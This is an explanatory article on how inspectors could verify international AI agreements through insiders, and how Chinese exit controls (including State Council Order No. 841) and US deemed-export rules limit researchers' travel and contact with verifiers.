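# Government limits on AI researchers' travel and contact, and the verification of AI agreements

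## How inspectors learn from people when checking an AI agreement

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep its rules. The term comes from arms control, where a state that gives up a weapon wants evidence that its rival has done the same. States would need similar evidence if they agreed to limit artificial intelligence (AI), for example by capping the computing power used to train a model or by banning some lines of research. The verifier, which may be another state or an international body, would check the inspected state's compliance. It would get some of its evidence from buildings and machines, and some from people who know what an AI project is doing. Governments increasingly decide where those people may travel, whom they may talk to and who may work beside them.

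Official talks have not reached limits on AI training or research. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Each country would report its own incidents under that system, whereas a limit on training or research would need outside checking.

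### What instruments miss

A large data centre is hard to hide because it draws a great deal of power, gives off heat and holds thousands of specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list satellite and infrared images, electricity readings, customs records and bank data among the ways to look for one without the host's consent. None of these reliably shows what the chips are computing, since the same hardware can train a forbidden model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that outside observation alone cannot verify rules on how states develop AI.

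A better training method leaves even less for inspectors to see, since it can exist as a few lines of code or only in someone's head. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate covering the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. About half were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips), or roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations in total. Eight such chips fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

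Practitioners report that many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so a team that wants to advance the state of the art must at some point run bigger tests, which are easier to detect. Researchers also keep notes, code and experiment logs, which an inspector with a warrant could read, but only if someone tells the inspector which office to search.

People-based verification (some papers say "personnel-based") relies on what people disclose in interviews, as whistleblowers or to intelligence services. Here an insider is anyone who knows enough about an AI project to reveal a violation. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter for frontier AI. The number depends on who is counted. The leading companies have thousands of technical staff, but including every software engineer and chip-company employee would bring the total to tens of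 millions.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six layers of verification, so that one can catch a violation when another fails. Three are technical and use security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power draw. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These use people, and they rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret.

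A whistleblower reveals a violation on purpose. Baker and colleagues describe a formal programme, accepted by the inspected state, in which employees are allowed to see what their employer has declared to the verifier and report anything that does not match what they know. An engineer who knows of no violation may still notice a wrong number. Baker and colleagues consider it an advantage that the programme is simple, has precedents and needs no new technology. Its weakness is that its effect depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

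The usual precedent for rewarding whistleblowers under an AI treaty is the scheme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that their information brings in. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day in customer funds. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three shared $83 million. The precedent is imperfect because those three informed on a company to their own government, whereas an AI insider might have to inform on the government itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that a reward from abroad may look like paying citizens to defect. It relies more on conscience, since people inside a secret project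 may themselves fear what they are building.

Interviews can expose a violation that the interviewees meant to hide, because several people telling the same lie may contradict each other. As a precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well a prepared group could lie. Reliable lie detection would help, but they decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. Scher, by contrast, would sponsor the research and treat even a weak signal of deception as a reason to investigate further.

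National intelligence covers human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. Its great advantage is that it doesn't need the inspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. The draft treaty likewise relies mainly on member states for key intelligence. But spying is more adversarial than the other layers, third countries find its results hard to check, and its effectiveness against a hidden AI project is unclear. Harack and colleagues add that a government that knows of a violation may keep quiet because publishing the evidence could expose the source.

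Whistleblower programmes and interviews attract attention largely because they are available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates both as highly feasible in under a year, while most of the technical methods it surveys need years of research first. If states wanted an agreement soon, people would have to supply much of the evidence. Scher's later catalogue of 28 mechanisms also ranks whistleblowers first for finding covert projects, followed by two kinds of intelligence gathering and then interviews.

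### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues counted the names in the published contributor lists of three large models to show how many people work on one.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are not a guide to how projects are staffed now. The companies also define "contributor" differently, and OpenAI's list appears to omit the Microsoft staff who designed and managed the infrastructure. The lists probably also exclude product staff, suppliers' employees, and the people who build and maintain data centres.

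The lists also include too many people for a verifier's purposes. A person named on one worked on a model the company was happy to announce, but might know nothing of a hidden training run nearby. A state that meant to cheat would give the hidden run a smaller team. Wasil and colleagues identify secrecy and a small organisation as the way to evade a whistleblower scheme, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce staff numbers further.

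The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on the number of insiders. Suppose that each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it (an invented figure). With *n* insiders, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 94 per cent for 287 people and about 18 per cent for 20. The chance for the group of 20 would be even lower in practice, because a government would choose them for their loyalty, making each of them less likely to report.

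Who the insiders are depends on the violation. According to Baker and colleagues, a hidden data centre involves the most people: researchers, the officials who gave the order, construction and maintenance workers, suppliers of chips and energy, and finance, procurement and legal staff. Secret use of a known data centre involves the people who run it. A false declaration about a known project may involve only researchers, officials and whoever deceives the monitoring equipment.

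All of these are large projects, with thousands of chips running for months. The kind of forbidden research that worries Scher might take a few people and a single server. So the violation that instruments are worst at detecting may also be the one with the fewest people for inspectors to question, at least until the state wants to use the result in a big training run and more people learn about it.

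### What a state can do to its own staff

Harack and colleagues expect less from insiders. They think interviews across an organisation can give a verifier fairly high certainty when the stakes are low, because nobody would go to extraordinary lengths to cheat. But a state that believes its security is at stake can keep witnesses away from the interviewers and give sensitive work only to people it trusts, and a treaty clause that obliges staff to tell the truth changes little.

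Harack and colleagues test this pessimism about whistleblowing against a strong design. Designated employees travel regularly, one at a time, to a secure neutral building. Each gives a single yes-or-no answer about compliance, and the organisers pool the answers before either side sees them. Limiting the answers to yes or no protects the state's secrets, and pooling them protects the employees. The state can still defeat the scheme by hiding the forbidden work from everyone in it, or by privately warning the whole group that all will suffer if anyone reports a violation. An honest state could not prove that it had made no such threat, since it is much harder to show that something does not exist than that it does. They end by assuming that whistleblowing can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects.

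The two reports disagree less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues concede they do not know whether any incentive would overcome a determined effort to divide up knowledge and secure loyalty. Their better argument is that people help protect the technical layers, because a state that wants to tamper with a chip or fake a sensor reading needs more specialists, and each is another possible witness. Harack and colleagues would rather focus on hardware, because it is easier to list all the world's leading AI chips than everyone who might know a given fact.

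Combining verification layers also gives less protection if they can fail together. In the standard calculation, given by Harack and colleagues, a violator with a 20 per cent chance of evading one mechanism and a 5 per cent chance of evading another has a 1 per cent chance of evading both, provided the two fail independently. Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent. That is plausible for a power meter and a whistleblower, but much less so for whistleblowing, interviews and the recruitment of human sources, which all draw on the same insiders. A rule that keeps those insiders at home or silent weakens all three at once.

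### Informal channels, and what any channel requires

Governments also learn from insiders in ways that no treaty provides for. Researchers meet at conferences, change employers and emigrate. Experts from rival countries hold unofficial dialogues, sometimes with their governments' approval. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, came out of such contact and explores how far the two countries could cooperate on checking each other. Harack and colleagues urge states to make technical discussions of this kind politically possible.

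Researchers at a conference do not have to answer a foreign government's questions, so inspectors mostly get hints from informal channels like this. They may learn, for example, that a team has stopped publishing or that a researcher's former colleague has joined a project nobody will describe. Such hints can still help inspectors decide where to look. The IAEA systematically reads the open scientific literature for this purpose, and Scher thinks the practice would carry over to AI.

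A channel, whether formal or informal, works well only if the verifier can find the right person, the two can speak in private, the law allows that person to speak, and the person and their family are safe afterwards.

Finding the right people to interview is hard, because the inspected state draws up the staff list and could leave names off or send impostors. Baker and colleagues propose checking the list against publication records and social media, and testing whether people know what their jobs require. Small fields are easier to cover. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and thought that the best groups all knew each other. By contrast, the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each employ around 100,000 people, far too many to interview.

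Encryption does not guarantee privacy if the state has tampered with the employee's computer or pointed a camera at the screen. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer visits to a building that the verifier guards. The inspected state would have to send relevant staff at intervals, and every visit would last the same amount of time, so that its length would not reveal who had talked at length. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct, but the interview would no longer be private if that meant having an official in the room.

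AI staff often owe confidentiality to their employers, and some hold state secrets, so the law can restrict what they tell inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides announce in advance what an employee may disclose. Employees could describe a violation and suggest where to investigate further, but they could not hand over copies of models, data or code. A state can threaten a witness's relatives as easily as the witness, so several proposals include asylum.

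The channels meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Channel | Finding the person | Speaking in private | Speaking lawfully | Safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programme | Insider comes forward, or attends a scheduled visit | Building under the verifier's guard | Agreed limits on disclosure | Anonymity, with asylum as a fallback |
| Interview | Inspected state must produce the right staff | No minder or recording | Treaty must override secrecy duties | Hard, since the state knows whom it sent |
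| Intelligence recruitment | Agency must identify and approach the insider | Secret contact, easier abroad | Usually a crime at home | Lasting secrecy, or escape |
| Conference | Both must be able to attend | Conversation away from colleagues | Public or cleared material only | Little risk if the talk stays general |
| Unofficial dialogue | Organisers must invite people close to the work | Closed sessions | Depends on official tolerance | Depends on official tolerance |
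| Job move | New employer recruits the insider | Easier after departure | Confidentiality duties may outlast the job | Old employer may sue |
| Emigration | Insider or host country makes contact | Host country can arrange it | Home secrecy law may still apply | Relatives may remain behind |

### Four kinds of restriction

Government restrictions on researchers interfere with these conditions at different points.

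A government can keep a researcher in the country by requiring official permission for each trip abroad (exit approval) or by ordering that a named person not leave at all (an exit ban). Either can prevent the researcher from attending foreign conferences, being interviewed on neutral ground or emigrating. Inspectors could still interview the researcher inside the country, where the state can most easily watch them.

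Restrictions on speaking apply wherever a researcher goes. They include secrecy laws, rules on contact with foreigners, and the lasting duties of secrecy and reporting that come with a security clearance (a government finding that a person may see classified information). A researcher with a valid passport and a plane ticket may still be unable to lawfully tell an inspector anything useful.

Entry restrictions, such as visa refusals, reduce the number of foreigners who visit laboratories, attend conferences or take jobs in the country. Restrictions on access to the work apply to foreigners who are already there, so a foreign engineer can work in a laboratory for years without seeing its most important code. United States law, for instance, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's own country, known as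 a deemed export.

Besides restricting whether existing insiders can leave or speak, a government can limit entry and access, which determines how many foreigners become insiders. The number of foreign insiders matters to a verifier because foreign employees can usually go home, where the inspected state cannot easily reach them.

Harack and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, limited where its scientists could live and travel and whom they could meet. In principle, a state could use similar controls on AI researchers to support an agreement, by showing that people with dangerous skills work only on permitted projects. But a verifier who sees that an official has refused a travel request can't tell from the refusal whether the official is protecting a trade secret or hiding a training run.

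## China's controls on foreign travel by AI researchers

China now requires some AI researchers at private companies to get official permission before they travel abroad. Journalists learned of this from unnamed sources and have not identified a published rule behind it. A separate regulation, in force since September 2026, lets officials bar citizens who break technology-export rules from leaving the country. News stories often mention the two measures together, although they apply to different people and work in different ways.

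### Warnings and passports in 2025

In the earliest reported step, Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to stay away from the United States, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report at the end of February 2025. Other accounts differ on how firm this was. Table.Media's *Tech race* (2025) describes an order, while GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, with no formal ban. Bloomberg later described it the same way as GZERO Media, so "warning" is probably the better word.

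According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, Chinese officials feared that experts would leak sensitive information, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, and that the United States would detain executives for diplomatic leverage. They wanted executives to visit the United States and its allies only when absolutely necessary. Their warning left the decision to the traveller. It also covered only some destinations, so a researcher who heeded it could still have met a foreign official in a country not allied with the United States.

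Executives at DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that had just become famous for its R1 model, barred some research and development staff from traveling abroad freely, according to three people familiar with the company cited in The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. Two others said that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The Decoder reported that staff working on AI models had to surrender their passports. It was unclear how many of the roughly 130 employees this affected, or whether the idea came from the company or the state.

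An employer that holds an employee's passport can keep the employee in the country without any official decision. No agency has to give reasons or put a name on a border list, and the employee has no ruling to appeal.

Asianet Newsable's *China's AI 'National Treasure' DeepSeek restricts engineers' travel over data leak fears* reported the restrictions at DeepSeek on 17 March 2025. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, written in May 2026, mistakenly places them in March and "earlier this year", which would mean 2026. About fourteen months, not two, passed between the first reports about DeepSeek and the first reports of a wider scheme, so the policy moved more slowly than the later date implies.

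### Exit approval since 2026

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that government agencies had begun to require selected people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before leaving the country. The agencies had already informed some start-up founders, researchers and executives of the requirement. Previously, some AI engineers had to report their travel plans to the authorities but did not necessarily need permission.

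China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, and state-owned enterprises commonly hold their senior executives' passports. These restrictions had mostly not applied to private companies. The selection method is also unusual because, according to Bloomberg's sources, officials list people they judge critically important to the country, not only by rank or employer. A junior researcher with a rare skill could therefore need permission to travel while a more senior manager at the same company did not.

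*怕都跑去美國？* (Huang, 2026) summarises for Taiwanese readers a Bloomberg report of 28 September that China had extended its travel restrictions to the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, who now needed permission even for short trips. Agencies had told founders of well-known start-ups and heads of strategically important companies about the wider restrictions. Bloomberg's reporters stressed that this was not a blanket ban on travel, and they did not know whether it covered the families of everyone on the list. *Побоюються витоку технологій* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same story, adds that two of the sources knew of several specialists whom agencies had told to clear their relatives' trips. The government planned to lengthen the list over time.

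Letting a researcher travel is less risky for the state when it controls the researcher's relatives. An engineer whose family stays in Hangzhou has a strong reason to return from a conference in Singapore. This control also makes any offer of asylum less attractive, because an insider would have to accept it without their family.

The reports do not establish how many people are on the list, which agency makes the final decision, how often it refuses permission, or whether anyone can appeal. The Next Web mentions several thousand researchers without giving a source, and Bloomberg said it was unclear how widely the curbs would apply. There is little evidence that private firms other than DeepSeek hold researchers' passports. The Next Web describes researchers at several firms handing theirs in and attributes this to Bloomberg, but the Bloomberg report describes researchers needing permission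 before trips and mentions passports only in connection with state-owned enterprises.

Nearly all the detail on exit approval comes from Bloomberg, which cites unnamed people. The Taiwanese and Ukrainian articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently. In May the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not answer a faxed request for comment, and neither did representatives of Alibaba and DeepSeek. However, the *Wall Street Journal*, The Information and Bloomberg, each using its own sources, have described successive steps towards tighter travel controls. The scheme probably exists, but its size is unknown.

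### State Council Order No. 841

The published regulation has a much firmer basis. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it as Order No. 841. *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (Mok, 2026) says it was promulgated on 22 July 2026. State media announced it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Most of its 19 articles deal with other matters, such as safety warnings for tourists, foreigners' visas and the agencies that help people apply for travel documents.

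Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* contains three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. Sinocism (2026) gives the article in Chinese and English.

| Ground | What the citizen has done | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document or border offence | Received administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
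| Conduct abroad | Engaged in unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the home province's government after an embassy or other body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Technology | Violated export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | State Council departments, including the commerce department | No limit given |

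The technology ground matters most for AI researchers, and its wording gives officials broad discretion because the danger need only be possible. Officials can impose a ban for a document or border offence only if the police have already imposed administrative detention, a short detention that needs no trial. Article 4 contains no such condition for technology violations, so officials could apparently impose a ban before any court or agency had punished the person.

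The technology ground also has no time limit. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), a briefing from the law firm DLA Piper, points this out to multinational companies. A ban might last a few months or the rest of someone's career. A long ban could make a witness useless even if it eventually ended, since an AI training run lasts months and its methods may soon be out of date.

Article 6 requires the body that decides on a ban to notify the immigration authorities, who enforce it at the border, and to tell the banned person in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to seek redress. It need not tell the person if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". When immigration officers stop someone, they tell the person only what the deciding body has authorised. An engineer could therefore first learn of a ban at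 the airport and never find out the reason.

The notice rule offers some protection in ordinary cases, because someone who knows the alleged violation can contest it and show the decision to a lawyer or a journalist. But a dispute over advanced AI is the kind of case in which officials could most easily invoke the national security exception. The exception is therefore likely to matter more to an AI researcher than to a tourist who lied on a form.

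Article 3, which does not concern technology, also restricts travellers by requiring the stated reason for a trip to be true and lawful. Immigration officers may ask for documents and electronic data to check the reason, and may refuse exit to anyone who makes a false statement. Organisations that write invitation letters are responsible for their contents. *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (Chen, Duan and Xie, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, puts the fine for a false letter at 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for an organisation and 5,000 to 10,000 yuan for an individual.

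### Where the law and the practice part

Song and Guan, who also practise at Han Kun, read the order narrowly. They think officials may not use it to keep someone in China solely because of that person's occupation or employer; there must be a violation that could endanger industrial or technological security. They add that the order creates no new exit approval system.

By contrast, Bloomberg's sources describe a practice in which people need permission before a trip because their work is important, with no suggestion of wrongdoing. Article 4 also contains no rule for spouses or children. If Song and Guan are right, the order cannot be the legal basis for the list. The timing also suggests that it is not, since agencies were already requiring permission in May, two months before the State Council published the order.

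An older law, the Exit and Entry Administration Law, is a better candidate for the legal basis of these restrictions. Under Article 12(5) of the law, which took effect in 2013, a citizen may not leave if State Council departments decide that the departure could endanger national security or interests. The citizen need not have violated any law. Officials could argue that the departure of an engineer with rare knowledge is a danger, and they could stretch the same argument to the engineer's children. No report has confirmed that officials rely on this provision.

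The permission requirement could also be a workplace rule. Song and Guan describe such rules for public officials, who often need their organisation's approval for private trips and hand over their passports for safekeeping. An official who skips the procedure has generally broken an internal rule, but border guards can stop that official only if a competent authority has formally imposed an exit ban and notified them. If private AI companies have adopted similar rules at the government's request, an engineer without permission might still be able to board a plane, but would probably lose their job.

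Song and Guan's reading deserves some caution, because they are advising companies on how to comply and the commerce ministry is not bound to agree with them. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore was less reassuring in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong said that the authorities can define security and criminal activities vaguely and change those definitions easily, and that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only once there are cases.

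The order may also affect people who are not on any official list. Song and Guan advise companies to sort staff by sensitivity and apply suitable checks before each group travels. They include AI research and development staff among those who need particular attention. Chen and colleagues also recommend that companies review foreign assignments as part of their export-control procedures. A cautious legal department may then refuse trips that the government would have allowed, without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

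### How technology rules could widen the exit bans

Officials applying Article 4 must find the violation in other rules, such as China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence, because the article does not list forbidden technologies. When the government adds an item to that catalogue, it also creates another possible reason for an exit ban without changing Order No. 841.

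The State Council's regulation on outbound investment, Order No. 837, came into force on 1 July 2026. Article 13 prohibits investors from exporting banned technology, or restricted technology without a licence, and it treats the movement of people as one way of exporting it. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* translates the article, which mentions sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work in another country, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training abroad. Guidance across borders needs no travel, so video calls could count as exporting technology.

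Chen and colleagues link Article 13 of the investment regulation directly to the technology ground for exit bans. The regulation defines forms of transfer that involve people, and Order No. 841 lets officials stop people who break such rules from leaving China. The link is imperfect because Article 13 applies to investors. That term includes companies and individual residents, so the article could easily cover a founder who moves a start-up abroad. It is less clear whether it covers an employee who merely accepts a posting in the new office, though other technology-export rules might still apply.

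The second set of rules is still a draft. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for critical settings such as national defence. It would restrict exports of models with certain capabilities or more than two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It also covers technologies for designing AI processors and memory chips.

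If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, it could restrict what a Chinese company's founder teaches staff abroad. For example, a founder might fly to the company's new laboratory in Singapore and teach the team how to train a model with three trillion parameters, without an export licence. That could breach Article 13 of the investment regulation, because the founder is an investor who has transferred restricted technology through training, even if the founder carried no files out of China. If the commerce ministry thinks that this may endanger China's technological security, it can order an exit ban the next time the founder is in China.

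The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). A researcher could therefore explain a published method at a conference, but might need a licence to explain the laboratory's unpublished improvements. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and must do so until the final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

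### The Manus founders

The best-known exit bans in Chinese AI came before either regulation. Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, a start-up that began in China and later moved to Singapore. While the Chinese authorities were investigating the deal, they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, Bloomberg reported, citing the *Financial Times*. In April 2026 Beijing told Meta to undo the purchase. By September Meta had begun to separate the two companies' operations and data systems.

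Moving the company to Singapore did not protect the founders once they were in China. An exit ban let the authorities keep them in the country during a dispute over a company legally based elsewhere. Exit bans would have the same effect in a dispute about an AI agreement. If a Chinese researcher employed in London came home to visit a parent, the authorities could stop the researcher from leaving again.

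The case also shows that Beijing did not need Order No. 841 to act. Bloomberg's account does not identify the legal basis for the two bans. Under the new order, officials could try to justify the same bans on the technology ground by arguing that the founders had moved restricted technology abroad along with their staff. They would have to allege a violation and, in principle, give written reasons, which could leave a founder slightly better off than before. But the order also gives the commerce ministry and other departments an explicit power to impose a ban of unlimited length for a technology offence.

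The evidence that Manus caused everything that followed is weak, though it may well have made an existing policy stricter. Bloomberg's sources said in May that the travel restrictions were not necessarily linked to the case, and Huang, summarizing the September report, likewise found no evidence that the case had triggered them. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* notes that the investment regulation took more than a year to draft and that neither its text nor the official explanation mentions any particular incident. The warnings and the DeepSeek restrictions also came more than a year before Beijing blocked the sale.

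### Beijing's reasons, and the record so far

The government has explained its published rules in general terms. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), an official notice, gives the aims of Order No. 841 as standardising border administration, protecting travellers' lawful rights and safeguarding sovereignty, security and development interests. Song and Guan recount that officials at a press briefing presented the order mainly as a way to fill gaps in the safety of Chinese travellers, the entry of foreigners and the regulation of visa agencies, and did not present technology as a main purpose.

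The safety concern is real, since criminal gangs have lured Chinese citizens abroad and forced them to work in online scams. After the announcement caused alarm, the Cyberspace Administration of China said the measures targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. Outside observers focused more on technology. The consultancy Trivium, quoted in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), saw the order as another sign of how serious China is about stopping the transfer of key technology and technical knowledge.

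The commerce ministry said the draft export list was meant to strengthen security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Officials have not publicly acknowledged the practice of exit approval, so they have not explained it. Journalists, citing anonymous sources, have reported motives for it such as preventing leaks and keeping executives from being detained abroad.

None of these reasons concerns arms control or the verification of an AI agreement. The controls look like a response to commercial and strategic competition, and any effect on future inspectors is a by-product. China could therefore loosen them for an agreement without giving up their purpose. But a government that later decided to cheat could use the existing controls instead of introducing new ones that might arouse suspicion.

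By early December 2026, no exit ban on an AI researcher under the technology ground appeared to have become public, and the draft export list did not appear to be final. The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that officials have not used the power, because the order had been in force for less than three months and Article 6 allows them to withhold notice even from the person they ban. Families also have reason to keep quiet while they hope for permission to travel.

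### An engineer who wants to talk to a verifier

If China joined an agreement that limits the size of training runs, an engineer at a Chinese company might know that one run was over the limit and want to tell a foreign verifier. The engineer's options would depend partly on where the conversation took place.

If a meeting is held in China, Chinese researchers don't need permission to go abroad. But the verifier's staff would have to enter the country, and under Order No. 841 officials can refuse entry to foreigners on one of China's countermeasures lists. The staff would also want to be sure they could leave. Article 4 concerns only Chinese citizens, but Chong pointed to reports of exit bans on foreigners as well. Chong's example was Min Zin, an American political analyst who, according to the US government, was taken into custody in Yunnan province in June 2026. China says Min Zin is suspected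 of breaking Chinese law.

The next difficulty is determining what the engineer may tell a verifier. Saying "The run in that building uses twice the declared number of chips" reveals a fact about compliance without explaining any technology. But if the verifier asks how the company could train such a model so cheaply, an honest answer might describe an unpublished method, which the government could treat as restricted technology. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether oral communications could amount to a transfer across the border, but they leave the question open, so an engineer would have to guess.

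A wrong guess could trap the engineer in China under an exit ban with no time limit. The disclosure limits that Baker and colleagues propose would lower this risk but not remove it, because a spoken explanation can also transfer technology.

Other laws also apply to the conversation. Article 22 of the investment regulation covers people in China who need to give evidence abroad in certain investment disputes or in related investigations by foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies. They must follow the rules on state secrets, data security and technology exports, and get any permission the law requires. Tracking People's Daily expects this to give the state a veto over what foreign courts and regulators learn. A treaty inspector probably isn't a judicial or law-enforcement body, so the article might not apply directly. But the secrecy and export rules it refers to exist independently of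 it and would still apply unless the agreement created an exception.

An engineer on the list who would rather talk abroad must first ask permission to travel. If the application truthfully gives the purpose as a meeting with a verifier, the government learns that the engineer intends to talk. Mentioning only a conference is risky, because immigration officers may ask for electronic data to check the reason for a trip, and the messages that arranged the meeting could be on the engineer's phone. If officers found them, they could refuse exit for the false statement, without accusing the engineer of any technology offence.

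An engineer who is not on the list may be able to leave freely, since Order No. 841 contains no general duty to seek permission. On the engineer's return, however, officials might treat the conversation as an unlawful activity abroad that endangered national security and interests, and ban further travel for up to three years. They might instead treat it as an unlicensed transfer of technology, which allows a ban of any length. An engineer who had spoken in public, or whom colleagues had seen entering the verifier's building, would have to weigh that risk before flying home.

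People who have already settled abroad are easier for a verifier to reach, because exit controls do not affect them while they stay away and they can speak in a safe place. But their knowledge becomes outdated. Someone who left a laboratory in 2025 can describe how it was organised and who worked there, but probably not what it is training now. Bloomberg's reporters expected the restrictions to push ambitious engineers into choosing early in their careers whether to stay or go. If they were right, more of those abroad would have left before learning anything secret.

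The list of people who need exit approval could help a verifier decide whom to interview. Chinese agencies have apparently identified the individuals they consider critical to the country's AI, regardless of rank, so the list would be a better starting point than any company's staff directory. China would be reluctant to share it, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to decide whom to recruit.

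In an agreement, China could promise to let designated researchers visit the verifier with their families, and could declare that answers within agreed limits do not count as technology exports. The exit bans in Article 4 would not prevent these visits, because officials can choose whether to impose them. But officials would still have that choice after the agreement. They could allow the first ten visits and refuse the eleventh, for national security reasons that they need not explain.

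## United States export controls on sharing AI knowledge with foreigners

Most AI researchers at American companies can travel abroad without asking the government. The main American restrictions concern what foreigners may learn, and they apply inside the country as well as at its borders. Under the law, an engineer in California who explains a controlled process to a colleague from Shanghai in the same office has exported it to China.

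The restrictions come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology with possible military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. For decades the regulations mattered mostly to chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities. In June 2026 the department used them to cut off foreigners' access to two AI models, including access by foreign employees of the company that built the models.

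### The deemed export rule

The deemed export rule, in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, covers technology and source code. "Technology" means, roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Source code is a program as people write it. The rule leaves out object code, the version that a computer runs, so a foreign employee may be allowed to use a program but not to read its source code.

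Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is released when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. A sketch on a whiteboard is enough, and Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, also mentions demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits. But the foreign person has to learn something, and a visitor who walks past a rack of servers learns nothing about the code running on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one either.

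Sharing technology with a foreigner counts as exporting it to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as Canadian. The separate regulations for weapons technology, known as ITAR, are stricter and consider every citizenship the person has ever held.

The deemed export rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents, as BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* also lists people with protected status under immigration law, such as refugees, as exempt. If two Chinese citizens both had parents in Shanghai, the rule would cover the one on a work visa but not the one with a green card.

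A deemed export needs a licence only if the employer would need one to send the same technology to the person's country. The employer has to check this, and the answer depends mainly on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive items. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that exceptions let employers release certain listed technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until BIS decides.

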